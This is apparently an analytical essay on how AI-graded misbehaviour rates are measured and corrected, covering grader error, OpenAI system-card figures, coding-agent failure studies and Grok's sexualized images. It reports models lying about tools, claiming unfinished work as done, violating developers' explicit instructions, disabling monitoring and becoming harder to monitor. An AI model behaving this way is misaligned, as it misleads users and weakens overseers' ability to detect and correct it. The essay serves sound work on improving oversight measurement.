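Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others. Sheahan and Carroll link these six to agentic work, where the model uses tools and carries out long tasks. They include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The factor of 37 is hard to reconcile with the same post's average error of only 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories, since these six make up most of them. The two figures must define or average the errors differently, and a few extreme ratios may dominate the larger one.

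Different behaviour is a plausible cause of the gap between production and WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user turns, and a model that hasn't used a tool has little occasion to lie about one. But differences in grader error could produce a gap just as large. In production, the grader flagged GPT-5.4 for lying about tools in about 0.2% of turns. If it flagged WildChat turns at one thirty-seventh of that rate, the whole gap could come from a grader that wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless turns in production and almost none in WildChat, with no difference in behaviour. Many of the gaps between prompt types in tests of safety classifiers are far larger than 0.2 percentage points.

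In one experiment, Sheahan and Carroll changed only the grader, regrading the same WildChat answers without showing it the model's private reasoning. The average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. So changing what the grader can see may change the error in one category by about a factor of three. This is well below a factor of 37, though hiding the reasoning is also a different change from switching to another kind of conversation.

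WildChat prompts reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its production rate, so short public chats can sometimes elicit even agentic failures. To explain the rest of the gap, OpenAI could have people review perhaps 50 flags from each source. If false alarms caused the gap, most of the production flags would be wrong.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's older o3 reversed the order of only five of the 105 pairs of models, but the two judges could easily share a bias. The order of 11 models also closely matched their order under Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which is better evidence for the ranking, but a correct ranking doesn't show that any of the rates is right.

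### Newer rates from OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has since published simulated rates with its model releases, and some of its comments on them concern the grader. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable answers on a set of difficult hate-speech prompts fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which produced false positives because such translations don't violate its policies.

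Those prompts were deliberately difficult, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic, but even a small effect could matter there. If one turn in 5,000 asked for such a translation and the grader flagged every one, that would add 20 flags per 100,000 turns, which is half of GPT-5.4's measured production rate for hate.

The same card reports an apparent increase in fabricated facts. OpenAI believes that the software that removes personal details from conversations may cause false positives in this category, possibly at different rates for the two models, which can create a false trend.

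OpenAI simulated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on conversations from the same source and compared the results. This removes the effect of changing prompts and much of the simulator's error. The median error was 1.5-fold when OpenAI checked the simulator against GPT-5.5's production rates. In the simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI played down the increases it found, partly because the grader for fabricated facts is "known to have lower precision".

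A grader's low precision alone is a weak reason to dismiss an increase in the measured rate of harmful outputs. If the grader's error rates are the same for the old and new models, false alarms add equally to both rates and make the relative increase look smaller than it is. False alarms can create an apparent increase only if they are more frequent for the new model.

OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. When a developer improves a measurement, the new results often can't be compared with the old ones unless it runs both versions side by side for a while.

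The opposite problem, a monitor that misses more misbehaviour, may affect the results for GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI states that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect its misbehaviour, has decreased. If the monitor's true-positive rate, the share of misbehaviour it catches, were half as high for Astra as for Sol, flags would halve even if the model had not improved. The rate may have fallen much less, in which case most of the improvement is real.

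### Coding agents and their users

Rates for coding agents are especially hard to compare because they have many possible denominators. *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of real coding agent use, contains 6,000 sessions, more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls. If an agent misbehaved 120 times in that data, in a different session each time, the rate would be 2% of sessions, 0.19% of prompts or 0.03% of tool calls.

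*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and counted episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. The count leaves out cases where developers quietly fixed the code themselves, so it partly measures how often people object.

GPT-5.4 first extracted 29,896 possible episodes. Tang and colleagues read 100 of these and noticed that GPT-5.4 often flagged behaviour that it judged to be bad but that the developer had not minded. They added a second pass in which GPT-5.4 checked each claim against the evidence, and only 53.9% of the episodes remained. A count based on the first pass would have been almost twice as high as one based on the second.

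Two people then reviewed 200 of the 16,118 remaining episodes and found 93% of them genuine (95% interval 89% to 96%). Using this result to correct for false alarms would lower the count to about 15,000. To check for misses, the reviewers rated how complete the results were in 30 sessions. The average was 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, but this rating can't be converted into a true-positive rate, so it can't be used to correct the count for misses.

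The study comes closer than most to reporting errors by type of use. The second pass kept 54.1% of the episodes from code editors and 53.4% from command-line tools, so the first pass seems to have produced unsupported claims about equally often in both. This gives some support to the study's comparison of the two, in which violations of a developer's explicit instructions made up 32% of episodes in editors and 49% on the command line. But GPT-5.4 did both passes and assigned the categories, so it could have made the same mistake each time. The human precision figure combines both kinds of session.

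### A case where the behaviour was common

Monitor errors matter much less when the behaviour is frequent. In January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted millions of images in response. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated for the New York Times that at least 41% of the images were sexualized pictures of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand.

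The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the share at 65% from a random sample of 20,000. It also counted men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so the gap between 41% and 65% doesn't show that either monitor was inaccurate.

According to Red Hot Cyber, the Center's monitor was GPT-4.1-mini, with an F1 score of 95%. The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that the Center scaled the 12,995 flagged images up to about 3.0 million without adjusting for the monitor's errors. If the monitor had the same F1 score on the sample, the true share of sexualized images was between 59% (if all its errors were false alarms) and 72% (if they were all misses), so the total would still be in the millions, as the headline says.

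Sexualized images of children were far rarer, at 101 in the sample, or 0.5%. At such a low rate, false alarms could have outnumbered the real cases, but the Center checked all the images of children by hand. Scaling up from the sample gives about 23,000 such images, with a 95% interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 that accounts only for sampling error. The hand check doesn't find images that the monitor missed, so the true number could be higher.

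In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images. It confirmed its clothing figures by examining 100 images. A check of that size can confirm a share near 50% to within about 10 percentage points, but it would be nearly useless for the 2% of people who appeared to be 18 or younger, since it would include only about two of them.

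### What the publishers report

The table shows what each publisher reports about its monitor. Where an entry is marked "Not reported", the company may still have measured error rates that it hasn't published.

| Rate | Unit | Monitor | Human checks | Correction for monitor errors | Errors by prompt type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams and colleagues | Assistant turns | GPT-5 Thinking | Earlier validation, no error rates given | None | Not reported |
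| Sheahan and Carroll | Regenerated final turns | GPT-5 Thinking | Not reported | None | Not reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 on internal coding | Regenerated final turns | Internal misalignment monitor | 84 transcripts, for misses | None | By severity only |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes | GPT-5.4, two passes | 200 episodes and 30 sessions | Second pass removes unsupported claims | Survival rate for editors and command line |
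| Conger and colleagues | Images | Two AI models | A selection of posts | Not reported | Not reported |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Images | GPT-4.1-mini | All images of children | For images of children only | Not reported |
| AI Forensics | Images | Google's Gemini, for age | 100 images | Not reported | Not reported |

None of them reports separate false-positive rates for different types of prompt, so an outsider can't tell whether a changing mix of requests has biased the trend. Pinterest also usually publishes uncorrected rates, but it corrects them when its labeller's errors exceed a stated limit.

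### When an uncorrected rate is enough

Uncorrected flag rates can be compared if the monitor's error rates are the same in both cases. The false alarms then cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, and the difference is J times the difference in prevalence, where J is the monitor's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The difference in flag rates therefore has the right direction if J is positive, but is only J times as large as it should be. The ratio of the two flag rates is less reliable because false alarms pull it towards 1.

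The publisher has to show that the monitor's error rates are the same for both models. Using the same monitor and the same prompts isn't enough, since Fiedler found that a judge's errors can differ greatly between two models answering the same questions. When the behaviour is rare, the two false-positive rates must differ by no more than a small fraction of the measured difference between the models.

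Suppose an old model draws 100 flags per 100,000 turns and a new one draws 70. Reviewers find that 60% of the old model's flags are correct, so 40 per 100,000 turns are false alarms. If the false-positive rate hasn't changed, the new model also has 40 false alarms, and only 30 of its 70 flags (43%) are correct. Detected misbehaviour has halved, so the 30% drop in flags understates the improvement. If instead the new model behaves like the old one and only the false alarms have fallen, 60 of its 70 flags (86%) are correct. Reviewing a hundred flags from each model would easily distinguish the two cases.

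To check whether the monitor misses more of the new model's misbehaviour, the developer also needs a sample of unflagged outputs, or a set of known cases from each model.

Dividing a low flag rate by the monitor's true-positive rate can also give an upper limit on prevalence. In its tests of GPT-5.5 on internal coding work, OpenAI flagged 0.01% of cases at the second-highest severity level, which covers actions such as disabling a monitoring system. Its monitor detected 97.6% of 21 transcripts that people had placed at that level and 69% of 63 borderline ones. Using the 69% rate, prevalence is at most about 0.0145%, before allowing for sampling error.

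That limit holds only if the monitor would catch other cases as reliably as the labelled ones. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how it found the 21 transcripts, and if the monitor had flagged them, the estimate of its true-positive rate would be too high. OpenAI also tested the monitor on unfamiliar misbehaviour by removing each transcript's category from the monitor's instructions. Fewer than half of the severe cases then reached the same level, so the upper limit for new kinds of misbehaviour would be above 0.02%.
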